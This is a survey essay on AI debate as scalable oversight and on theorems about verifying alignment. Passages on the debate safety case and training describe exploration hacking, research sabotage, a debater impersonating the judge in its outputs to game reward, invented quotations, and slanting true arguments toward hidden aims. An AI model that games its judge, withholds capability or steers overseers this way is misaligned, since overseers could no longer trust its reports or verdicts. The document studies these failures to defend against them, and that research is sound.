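Michael and colleagues used this comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where the debaters could read a text that the human judges could not. Judges were more accurate with debate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* adds that many errors under consultancy arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In 2024, Khan and colleagues had language models debate about hidden texts and found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. By contrast, *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which stronger consultants won more agreement from judges but made them less accurate.

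These experiments support the assumption that a judge will tend to side with the truth when two capable debaters choose the evidence. They don't test the theorem's conclusion, which concerns a judge who lacks computing power, because the judge in these experiments lacked information, as in the 2018 digit experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that the advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can see the text, which suggests that some of the advantage came from retrieving evidence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weak models as judges on tasks that included mathematics and coding. When the debaters had no more information than the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

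Newer experiments test whether debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test with 507 people. The topics were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated for three rounds. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, while the change with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%, was not statistically significant. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may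 be a return to chance. With about 100 people in each of the five conditions, the final 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points, so it isn't clearly better than guessing.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested the assumption about judges directly. They used AI to generate 68 debates about four detective stories, each with a known culprit. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: repeating an early framing, committing logical fallacies, using jargon or padding its speeches. They gave each trick to the truthful side in some debates and the other side in the rest, to separate its effect from that of the truth. Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

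That figure probably overstates the effect of an average trick, because the researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. The experiment had no condition without a debate, so it can't measure whether debate helps overall. Still, it shows that human errors in a debate are not purely random. Only 30% of participants identified the side using the trick, and those who did were less likely to vote for it.

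Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This looks like a large bias towards the first speaker, but each story had a fixed speaking order, so differences between the four stories could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

### Model judges and unequal debaters

Developers usually try to make the debaters equally able by using the same model for both. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic also has to be better than the judge. In their debates, one model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a copy of that model could agree or disagree. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

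They scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points, not significant |
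| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant |

In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked much less once given a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but developers could measure both factors before relying on debate.

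Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so almost all the benefit came from a single critique. This comes closer to testing the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem needs many rounds to take debate from the lower levels of the polynomial hierarchy to PSPACE. But the experiment used a few short rounds on existing benchmark problems, and didn't measure how the required number of rounds grows with problem size.

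The effect of debate on accuracy varies a lot between model judges. When Carro and colleagues used models as judges without giving them false beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a model therefore needs evidence about that model and can't rely on results from people.

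### What a safety case adds to the theorem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what such an argument would need if a developer had trained the system through debate. The hypothetical system is an AI research agent in an offline data centre. It works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper, after which the developer resets the data centre. The sketch concentrates on the danger that the agent sabotages the research.

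| Claim the developer must defend | What theory can contribute | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Training reached an approximate global equilibrium, where neither debater could gain much by playing differently | A proof that efficient models can play such an equilibrium | Evidence that training found one |
| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in only a small fraction of cases | A proof that the system answers as a slightly altered version of M would | Evidence that M gives true answers, that people judge well enough, and that small alterations do no harm |
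| The error rate stays low during deployment | A bound on the errors that occur while training continues | Debates about the agent's real work, with regular retraining on the results |
| The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation of how many bad actions to expect | Limits on what the agent can do, and an estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take |

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about this work, Pfau (2025) separates two requirements. The players must be honest at the game's equilibrium, and training must have reached that equilibrium. Rewards that stop rising are evidence of a local equilibrium, but a better strategy could still exist elsewhere.

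Debaters might also deliberately avoid some strategies, a problem called exploration hacking. If Bob knows a strong counterargument but never tries it in training, training can't reinforce it, and the game will seem to have settled. As one test, Buhl and colleagues propose freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence it wasn't holding back. They say nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking reliably, and they call this a major gap.

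For the last claim, they assume that every error does as much harm as possible. If the agent takes 500 actions in a run and 1% are bad, the developer should expect about five bad actions. That may be acceptable if sabotage would take 20 bad actions, but not if it would take one. The argument therefore works only in low-stakes settings, and only if separate runs can't coordinate. They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

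### Whether training finds good play

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters who don't know how the judge decides and have to learn it from a series of verdicts, a case most debate theorems leave out. They prove that some problems are impossible to learn this way if the debaters compete, though cooperating debaters could learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition therefore may not lead debaters to an honest strategy even when one exists.

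They also prove that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes in learning. In a standard model where the learner sees the correct label after each attempt, 100 wrong labels add about 100 mistakes, plus a smaller term. In the debate model, on some problems, the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge but at least a constant times d × k mistakes if the judge is wrong k times. With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that is on the order of 1,000 mistakes. These problems are specially constructed, so the result doesn't show how often this happens.

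In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained a large model through debate and compared this method with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). In RLAIF, an AI judge's verdicts serve as the reward. Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, solved competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model that the researchers never updated. It saw only Alice's solution in the baseline, but in the debate it also saw a critique from Bob, the same model in another role, whose reward was higher when Alice's was lower.

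Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. When a program that knew the right answers replaced the judge, the peak was 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference was larger later in training, when accuracy fell without debate but held up with it.

The researchers matched each debater against versions of its opponent from slightly earlier and later in training to see whether play had settled. Alice seemed to stop improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob somewhat sooner, with no sign that they were cycling between strategies. This supports the claim that they reached a local equilibrium but provides little evidence about whether they reached a global one.

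The debaters stayed evenly matched only because the researchers limited the length of critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge favoured. In another test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. He made slow progress, even though he could learn to classify solutions accurately when that was his only task. The judge therefore did not benefit from much of what Bob could have learned.

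With a weaker judge, limited to fewer than fifty words and no hidden reasoning, a rebuttal from Alice made verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy, which gives some support to the idea that more rounds help. But the debates got worse, as Bob invented quotations and Alice answered with capital letters and accusations. A theorem about optimal play doesn't predict which arguments training will produce.

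### What a correct verdict leaves open

In the standard theorems, a debate succeeds if the judge reaches the right answer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) proves that reaching the right answer doesn't determine what else the judge learns. For example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe can usually choose among several sound arguments. By choosing evidence that points to neglected maintenance, it can win with a true claim and also suggest who is to blame, even though the debate is only about whether the bridge is safe.

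If the debater slants each statement slightly, its chance of winning hardly changes, but the extra information builds up over a long debate. If it slants them more, it conveys more each time, but an honest opponent is more likely to catch it. The debater can pursue another aim in the range between these two, with little loss in its chance of winning. Holland and colleagues narrow this range by letting the opponent challenge a consistent slant across many statements, which gives the judge more to check.

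This result concerns the assumption that only the verdict matters, and does not affect the theorem about correct verdicts. It applies most to open-ended work, which has many acceptable answers. UK AISI gives the example of an AI system that picks, from many valid pieces of code, one that will be easier to attack later. UK AISI hopes for methods that would force a system to choose randomly among valid solutions, but lists finding them as an open problem.

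### How a failed assumption shows itself

A debater that exploits the judge's errors earns more reward as its answers get worse. In the baseline run at Google DeepMind, Alice learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or Bob. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Because the problems had known answers, Kenton and colleagues could see that her accuracy was falling. Without known answers, the same run would have looked like steady improvement.

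Developers can check human judges for bias by mixing in questions whose answers the developers know, although people may judge those better than the questions that matter. They can also reorder the same arguments, or cut the padding, and see whether the verdict changes. A change would reveal a bias even if nobody knows the right answer.

Unequal debaters are easier to spot, because one role wins almost regardless of whether the solution is correct. If training hasn't converged, debaters will keep improving against older versions of their opponents, or will cycle between strategies.

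Exploration hacking may not be visible in the rewards, which level off just as they would at a real equilibrium. A slanted transcript doesn't show up in accuracy figures either. To find one, developers would have to compare many debates and check whether the winning arguments repeatedly favour a conclusion that nobody asked about.

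## Reading theorems that say alignment cannot be verified

Some theorems seem to rule out verifying alignment. The most widely used is Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A property of behaviour depends only on what the program does, not on how the code is written. It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. "Never acts against its developers' intentions" appears to be such a property, so *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) suggests teaching students that guarantees of aligned behaviour "can never be total".

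The proof relies on Turing's result that halting is undecidable. Suppose a checker could decide, for every program, whether it would ever send out a certain password. We could then find out whether a program M stops on an input w by writing a new program that runs M on w without output and then sends the password. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops on w, so the checker would let us decide whether M stops, which no algorithm can do in general. The same proof works for any other non-trivial property if we replace sending the password with some behaviour that the checker would classify differently from running forever without output.

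### One checker for every program

Rice's theorem rules out a single checker that always finishes and is right about every program, but it doesn't make any particular program impossible to check. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) use the theorem to prove that alignment is undecidable for an arbitrary AI model, and they stress the word "arbitrary". *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* makes a much stronger claim, arguing from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently powerful AI model will be unpredictable. But a program that prints "hello" and stops is predictable, even if its programming language can express every computation.

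One way around the theorem is to prove that a single program is safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program never opens the safe, and so counts as safe, exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. A similar program opens the safe if it finds positive whole numbers with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for some n above 2. Nobody knew whether that program was safe until the mid-1990s, when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, that no such numbers exist. His proof showed that the program is safe, and it did not require a general checker.

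Another way is to restrict the design. Melo and colleagues point out that an ordinary feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed number of layers, always finishes. If its input has L bits, a program could try all 2ᴸ inputs and check every output. This makes the question decidable but impractical to answer, since even 300 bits allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ inputs. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to build systems from parts with proven properties. They also suggest a filter that runs a judging program on each output and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default, so the filtered system is certain to pass the judging program's test. This design avoids the computational limit, but somebody still has to write a program that recognises misaligned outputs, which Melo and colleagues call the main difficulty in practice.

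### Checkers that may answer "unknown"

A checker can also decline to answer. Pérez-Acle studies a gatekeeper who reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. If the rule is "never open the safe", the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until it opens the safe, but no procedure can confirm every safe program. For other rules, such as that the program's published report must not depend on a secret or that every request must eventually get an answer, no procedure can confirm every violation either.

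However, the gatekeeper only has to approve the programs it is obliged to approve and none of the forbidden ones, which doesn't require classifying every program. Pérez-Acle's examples include eBPF, which admits an extension to an operating system's kernel only if it can prove the extension safe, and proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with a proof that the gatekeeper can check.

Any list of rules that never approves an unsafe program must miss some safe ones. For any such list, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program of about the same length that the rules can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under those rules and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore be wrong, so the rules never produce one, and the program searches forever without opening the safe. Nobody needs such a program, and ordinary ones may be far easier to judge.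 Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language. Cautious methods gave a verdict on safety for 98.2% of them and were never wrong. For the rule about secrets, they gave a verdict on only 42.6% of the programs whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. Results for programs this short are weak evidence about the code that AI agents write.

A time limit makes all these questions decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so if the checker finishes well before the limit, its verdict on that program is wrong.

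### Why verifying neural networks is NP-hard

Rice's theorem doesn't apply to a network that always finishes, but a 2017 theorem by Katz and colleagues on ReLU networks does. Each unit in a ReLU network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Given such a network and a linear condition, such as "the output stays below 4", deciding whether some input breaks the condition is NP-complete. Deciding whether no input breaks it is the complementary problem, which is in co-NP.

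The reason is that a network can contain a satisfiability puzzle. Take the formula that served earlier as the first example of satisfiability:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y) and (not x or not z) and (not y or not z)

Let x, y and z be numbers from 0 to 1, and build a network that adds up one term for each clause:

- 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z)
- 1 − max(0, x + y − 1)
- 1 − max(0, x + z − 1)
- 1 − max(0, y + z − 1)

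The network then subtracts x − max(0, 2x − 1), and the same for y and z. This penalty is zero when the variable is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The output therefore reaches 4 only when the inputs are zeros and ones that satisfy the formula. Setting x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 gives 4, so the claim that the output stays below 4 is false. A fast way to check such claims for every network would give a fast way to solve satisfiability.

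Networks trained on images or text don't usually encode formulas, so the theorem doesn't predict how long it takes to verify one.

### Agarwal's verification trilemma

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, uses these results to argue that no verification procedure can have all of the following:

- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it certifies every aligned system, and the certificate covers the full range of inputs.
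- Tractability: it runs in time polynomial in the size of the system.

Agarwal considers a family of functions, each with an alignment score that depends only on its behaviour. The first theorem states that no sound and complete procedure for verifying alignment is tractable. For ReLU networks, this follows from a result by Katz and colleagues if P differs from NP. For architectures as general as a Turing machine, it follows from Rice's theorem. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have fixed context windows and finite precision, so the ReLU result is the relevant one.

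Agarwal states the theorem for any non-trivial alignment property, which is too broad for ReLU networks. Whether a network refuses one prompt is a non-trivial property, but a single run is enough to check it. The proof by Katz and colleagues covers linear conditions over a whole region of inputs. For families and properties that include those hard cases, the first theorem is enough to establish the trilemma.

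The second theorem is that a sound and tractable procedure cannot be complete. The proof assumes that the procedure sees only the system's answers to its tests, whereas Agarwal's definition gives it the whole system as input. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give the same answer to every test outside the gap between them, so a procedure whose tests all miss the gap can't tell them apart. But a procedure that can read θ only has to compare it with 0.05. Even one that can't read θ could tell these two classifiers apart by testing the input 0.05.

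With that premise stated, the theorem is that no finite set of black-box tests can rule out misbehaviour on every untested input. Agarwal argues that this limit would remain even if P = NP were proved. That is true for a black-box tester, but if P = NP, a verifier who reads the weights could quickly check linear conditions on ReLU networks.

Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1. A fast, sound method, which tracks the range of values each unit can take, certified regions covering up to 49% of that square but gave no verdict on larger ones. Agarwal says this confirms the trilemma. However, 32 units divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each, so an exact checker could go through them all almost instantly. The experiment shows that one fast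 method is imprecise, which doesn't establish a limit on every method.

The most useful part of the paper describes what developers can have instead. Exact solvers work on moderate-sized components but can take exponential time. Faster tools certify a bounded region of inputs. Benchmarks and red-teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, are cheap and widely applicable but don't show how the system behaves on untested inputs. Agarwal calls these tests complete because they pass every system that meets their own threshold, but an aligned system can still fail a benchmark. Agarwal advises anyone making a safety claim to state which property they give up, which inputs the claim covers and what falls outside it.

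### Whether choosing word meanings is understanding

Developers sometimes give an AI system written principles and have it criticise its own answers against them. In *NP-Hard Lower Bound Complexity for Semantic Self-Verification*, Young (2025) asks whether a system can verify that it has interpreted such principles correctly. The paper's theorem is that a problem called semantic self-verification is NP-complete.

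An input to this problem is a list of ambiguous terms, each with exactly two possible meanings, and a list of constraints on which meanings can go together. The answer is "yes" if some choice of meanings satisfies every constraint. This is satisfiability with variables renamed as terms and clauses renamed as constraints. The "self" in the name refers to a statement that its own terms have a consistent reading, but the computation would be the same if somebody else made the claim.

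Young illustrates it with three terms:

| Term | First meaning | Second meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Provide what users request | Serve users' best interests |
| Honest | Don't state falsehoods | Actively correct misconceptions |
| Privacy | Don't share data externally | Don't record conversations |

The two constraints are that a system that provides whatever users request must record conversations, and that a system that corrects misconceptions must serve users' best interests instead of providing whatever they request. Five of the eight combinations satisfy both, so the answer to the NP-complete problem of whether any combination does is "yes". That answer doesn't determine whether the system may record conversations, because three of the five combinations allow it and two don't.

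The formal problem therefore differs from understanding an instruction, which means finding the meaning its author intended. A consistent reading may not be that meaning. When it isn't, either the system lacks information about its developers or the developers never decided what the instruction should mean in that case.

Young recognises part of this gap and proposes a second problem, which is to decide whether all the valid readings agree on the safety-critical terms. Young conjectures that this problem is harder than the first. It is also more useful, because a "no" means the system should stop and ask a person. However, the only valid reading can still be wrong if somebody wrote the wrong constraints.

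The example is also easy to solve, because each constraint links two terms, and satisfiability with two variables per clause is in P, however many terms there are. The hardness proof needs constraints that link three terms. Young suggests writing principles with few dependencies, so that a system can settle their meanings one after another instead of searching all combinations, and this advice is sensible with or without the theorem.

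Young's test for false claims is less convincing. According to the test, a system that quickly answers questions involving complex rules cannot be fully verifying its interpretation. But the theorem is about all possible sets of rules, while a developer has only one set and can search for consistent readings of it once, before release, and store the result.

### How many bits agreement takes

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) treats alignment as a communication problem and concludes that encoding "all human values" is "inherently intractable". The model has N agents, some human and some AI, and M objectives. Each objective gives every possible state of the world a score from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and private information, and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at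 most ε with probability above 1 − δ.

The main lower bound is that there exist objectives and starting beliefs for which any method of communication needs at least on the order of

M · N² · log(1/ε)

bits. In an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Nayebi proves it with private random numbers. Each agent holds one, and the score is proportional to their sum. If one of two agents sends t bits about its number, the chance that their estimates agree is at most 2ε · 2ᵗ. So t must be at least log₂((1 − δ)/(2ε)).

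To agree to within 0.01 with 90% probability, a person and an AI system must exchange at least log₂ 45, or about 5.5, bits for each objective. For 1,000 objectives, that comes to about 5,500 bits, or 690 bytes. This minimum grows in proportion to the number of objectives, so it becomes exponential only if that number does, as in Nayebi's example of a separate objective for each state of the world. The proof also uses fresh random numbers for each objective, so nothing the agents learn about one helps with the next. But learning one of a person's values does help predict others. Someone who hates being lied to by doctors probably doesn't want lawyers to lie to them either.

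With more agents, the proof adds up the bits needed for every pair, although one message can serve many pairs. With 100 agents there are 4,950 pairs, and the sum is about 27,000 bits per objective. But the agents could pass a running total along a line and then send the final total back, which takes 198 messages. Using 19 bits per message keeps the rounding error within 0.01 and brings the total to about 3,800 bits. The difference widens as the number of agents, N, grows, so this example doesn't establish that the number of bits needed grows with the square of N.

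Nayebi calls the model a best case because the agents are rational, have unlimited computing power and face no adversary. That is true of the agents, but the theorem is a "there exist" claim, so it covers only the worst objectives for them to agree on. It doesn't show that the objectives people care about are hard to agree on, even under these ideal conditions.

For two agents with a single objective, Nayebi calculates a number of steps that far exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. This is an upper bound for one protocol, which is certain to finish within that many steps but may need far fewer.

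Nayebi also concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its developers want, is inevitable when the number of possible states is very large. One theorem behind this conclusion covers protocols that learn by sampling. In its hardest case, the agents' beliefs differ by an amount that shrinks exponentially with the number of states. With 100 states, they would need about 10⁴³ samples to notice the difference. But because scores lie between 0 and 1, a difference that small shifts their initial expected score by less than one part in 10⁴³. Nayebi advises agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating testing on the situations that matter most for safety, and this advice doesn't depend on such extreme cases.

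### From worst cases to "not solvable"

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (November 2026) cites Agarwal, Katz and colleagues, and Yao's *The Alignment Trap* (2025) under the claim that alignment is not solvable. The paper then argues, more carefully, that nobody can reliably build or certify an aligned system for open-ended conditions. It adds that the cited theorems are worst-case results that leave restricted systems and properties open, and defends worst-case analysis by saying that a general guarantee must also hold in rare or difficult cases.

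This defence confuses two kinds of worst case. A developer who wants a guarantee about one system needs it to hold for the worst input the system could receive, but the theorems are about the worst system a checker could receive. A system can be safe on every input, and have a short proof of its safety, even if every fast checker fails on other systems in the same family.

One of the paper's own examples is checking a design against a formula in linear temporal logic, a language for requirements such as "every request eventually gets an answer". This problem is PSPACE-complete. Yet engineers have used this kind of check on hardware and software for decades, as Yao notes, although checking very large designs remains infeasible.

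Yao cites a theorem that verifying the safety of highly expressive systems is co-NP-complete, but draws a much stronger conclusion, that alignment through machine learning rests on a "fundamental logical contradiction". No contradiction follows from the problem's difficulty, because a co-NP-complete problem has a correct answer for every input, and a slow program can find it. Yao also argues that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules, yet they need such a list to produce training examples. But people can label pictures of cats without being able to write down the rule they follow.

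*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* has a better objection to formal guarantees, and it doesn't involve complexity theory. A proof that a system meets its specification is only as good as the specification and the model of the world behind it.

### Whether a general agent stays within a verifiable class

Defenders of the impossibility results can reasonably reply that the designs people can verify may not be the ones they want to use. The network that Melo and colleagues describe reads one input, computes for a fixed time and stops. An agent that calls this network in a loop, keeps notes and runs programs it has written can carry out any computation that its memory and time allow. A proof about the network's layers doesn't cover those programs. Developers who want a general assistant have strong reasons to allow these abilities, but adding them takes the system out of the class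 that they could verify.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives the most developed version of this reply. It accepts that exhaustive search can in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe. But it proves that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite configurations, and argues that a self-modifying system might end up in any of them. It then represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. For a broad class of such rules, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the next change will preserve its safety status. The paper concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

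The theorem is correct, but this conclusion doesn't follow from it. Suppose that a program is safe if it prints a number other than 13, and that each modification adds 1 to whatever the program prints. No algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether the next modification preserves its safety status, because there is no general way to work out what a program prints or whether it prints anything. But if we know that a program prints 14, its successors will print 15, 16 and so on. These numbers are all greater than 13, so we can prove in one line that every successor is safe, even though each modification changes the program's behaviour.

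Defenders can fairly answer that nobody has such a proof for an agent that learns from experience and rewrites its own code. A developer could require every change to come with a proof that the new version is safe. The agent would have to give up useful changes that it couldn't prove safe, and a competitor without this rule might overtake it. How much capability the agent would lose is an open question that the theorems don't address.

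The paper also argues that AI supervisors can't solve the problem, since a supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general and would need its own supervisor. This holds for a supervisor that must judge any system without help, but not for one that only checks proofs. Lean's proof checker can check proofs written by AI systems far more complex than it is. Using this approach for alignment would still require a formal statement to prove, which we don't yet have.

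### What developers can and cannot promise

| Result | What it rules out | What developers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | A checker that always finishes and is right about the behaviour of every program | Prove one program safe, restrict the design, or turn away programs that the checker can't settle |
| Katz and colleagues on ReLU networks | A fast, exact check of linear conditions for every network, if P ≠ NP | Check smaller networks exactly, or larger ones with gaps |
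| Agarwal's second theorem | Certifying an unlimited range of inputs from a finite number of tests | Inspect the weights, or estimate how often the system fails on specified kinds of input |
| Young on self-verification | A fast way to find a consistent reading of every set of two-valued terms, if P ≠ NP | Ask people what they meant, and write rules with few dependencies |
| Nayebi's main lower bound | Agreeing on many unrelated objectives without communication that grows with their number | Agree on a few priorities, and use what related objectives have in common |
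| Undecidable persistence of safety | One algorithm that predicts, for every program, whether a change will preserve its safety status | Accept only changes that come with a proof |

The wording of a requirement also affects whether anyone can check it. Pérez-Acle proves that a procedure can confirm a requirement on visible behaviour only if a finite record of the program's actions is enough to establish it. "Publishes a signed statement before acting" meets this condition, but "never reveals the secret" does not. For requirements like the second, developers have to use a cautious checker, set a time limit or block the forbidden action as it happens. They can't substitute a requirement like the first, because a program can publish its signed statement and then reveal the secret.

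## Checking worst cases, problem sizes and unproved assumptions

A hardness theorem can be correct and concern exactly the problem a developer faces without limiting what the developer can do. Most such theorems are about the worst input of each size, so nearly all the other inputs may be easy. They describe how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily long, which may not matter at the sizes people use. Most also depend on a conjecture. In October 2026, AI models refuted one of the most widely used of these conjectures, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This had almost no practical effect, though it changed a great deal of theory.

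### Worst inputs and typical inputs

Quicksort, a standard sorting method, picks one item from a list, divides the rest into those that belong before it and after it, and sorts each group the same way. On a million items in random order, it makes about 25 million comparisons on average. But if it always picks the first item and the list is already in order, each division removes only that item, and the total is about 500 billion comparisons. Merge sort, another method, has a much better worst case, but Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that quicksort is still usually faster.

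NP-hard problems can behave the same way. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through every city on a map. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the best exact algorithms take roughly 2ⁿ steps for n cities, which for 85,900 cities is a number with nearly 26,000 digits. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI* reports that people have solved maps of that size exactly, because real maps aren't the worst possible ones. It also cites a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest possible, an error of less than five kilometres on a 10,000-kilometre route.

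Anyone who argues that a task is hard or easy on average has to name the distribution of inputs, just as they have to name the family of inputs before the task has a complexity class. For example, random formulas with three variables per clause are usually easy for solvers when there are far fewer than 4.26 clauses per variable, because almost all of them have solutions. Formulas close to that ratio are much harder. The formulas engineers write to check a circuit resemble neither kind.

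Good performance on typical inputs also doesn't protect against somebody who chooses the inputs. An attacker who can send lists to a server that uses the simple version of quicksort can make it do about 20,000 times as much work as usual. If the server picks the dividing item at random, the attacker can't know in advance which lists will be slow.

### What the Exponential Time Hypothesis claimed

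If P differs from NP, no algorithm solves satisfiability in polynomial time, but some algorithm could still be much faster than exponential. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), about 3-SAT, which is satisfiability with at most three variables in each clause. ETH states that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, where n is the number of variables.

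The hypothesis allowed for algorithms much faster than trying every assignment. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Its running time is the length of the formula multiplied by φⁿ, where φ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. Ignoring the formula's length, this cuts the time for 100 variables from the 40 trillion years of exhaustive search to about 25,000 years on the same machine. ETH implied that such improvements could reduce c, but not to zero.

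Researchers valued ETH because so many other limits followed from it. If someone can translate any 3-SAT formula of size n into a puzzle of about the same size, then an unexpectedly fast method for the puzzle would also give one for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. If the translation squares the size, the argument still works, but the limit it gives for the puzzle is only about 2^√n. Computational Complexity gives the example of finding k people in a network of n who are all friends with one another. Trying every group takes about nᵏ steps, and under ETH no method could do essentially better. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) write in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that the literature contains hundreds, if not thousands, of such results.

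### The refutation

OpenAI posted its preprint on 17 October 2026, and on 26 October both OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted ETH. The two algorithms are different, but both count the satisfying assignments of a formula in at most

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

steps for some constant C, apart from a polynomial factor. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for every positive c.

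*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea of one of OpenAI's two methods with three switches and two rules. The rules are "switch 1 or switch 2 is on" and "switch 2 or switch 3 is on". Five of the eight settings obey both. Because the rules share switch 2, counting the settings for each rule separately and multiplying would give the wrong total. The algorithm therefore adds a variable, T, and replaces switch 2 in the second rule with (1 − T) times switch 2 plus T times switch 3, which changes the count to 5 − 2T.

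At T = 1 the second rule involves only switch 3, so the puzzle splits into two independent parts. Switches 1 and 2 have three good settings and switch 3 has one, so the count is 3 × 1 = 3. The count is a straight line in T, so its value at T = 1 and its slope there, −2, determine its value at T = 0, which is 5. For a large formula the count is a curve, and the algorithm has to find its value and its rates of change at many values of T. Most of the difficulty is keeping the number of steps well below 2ⁿ.

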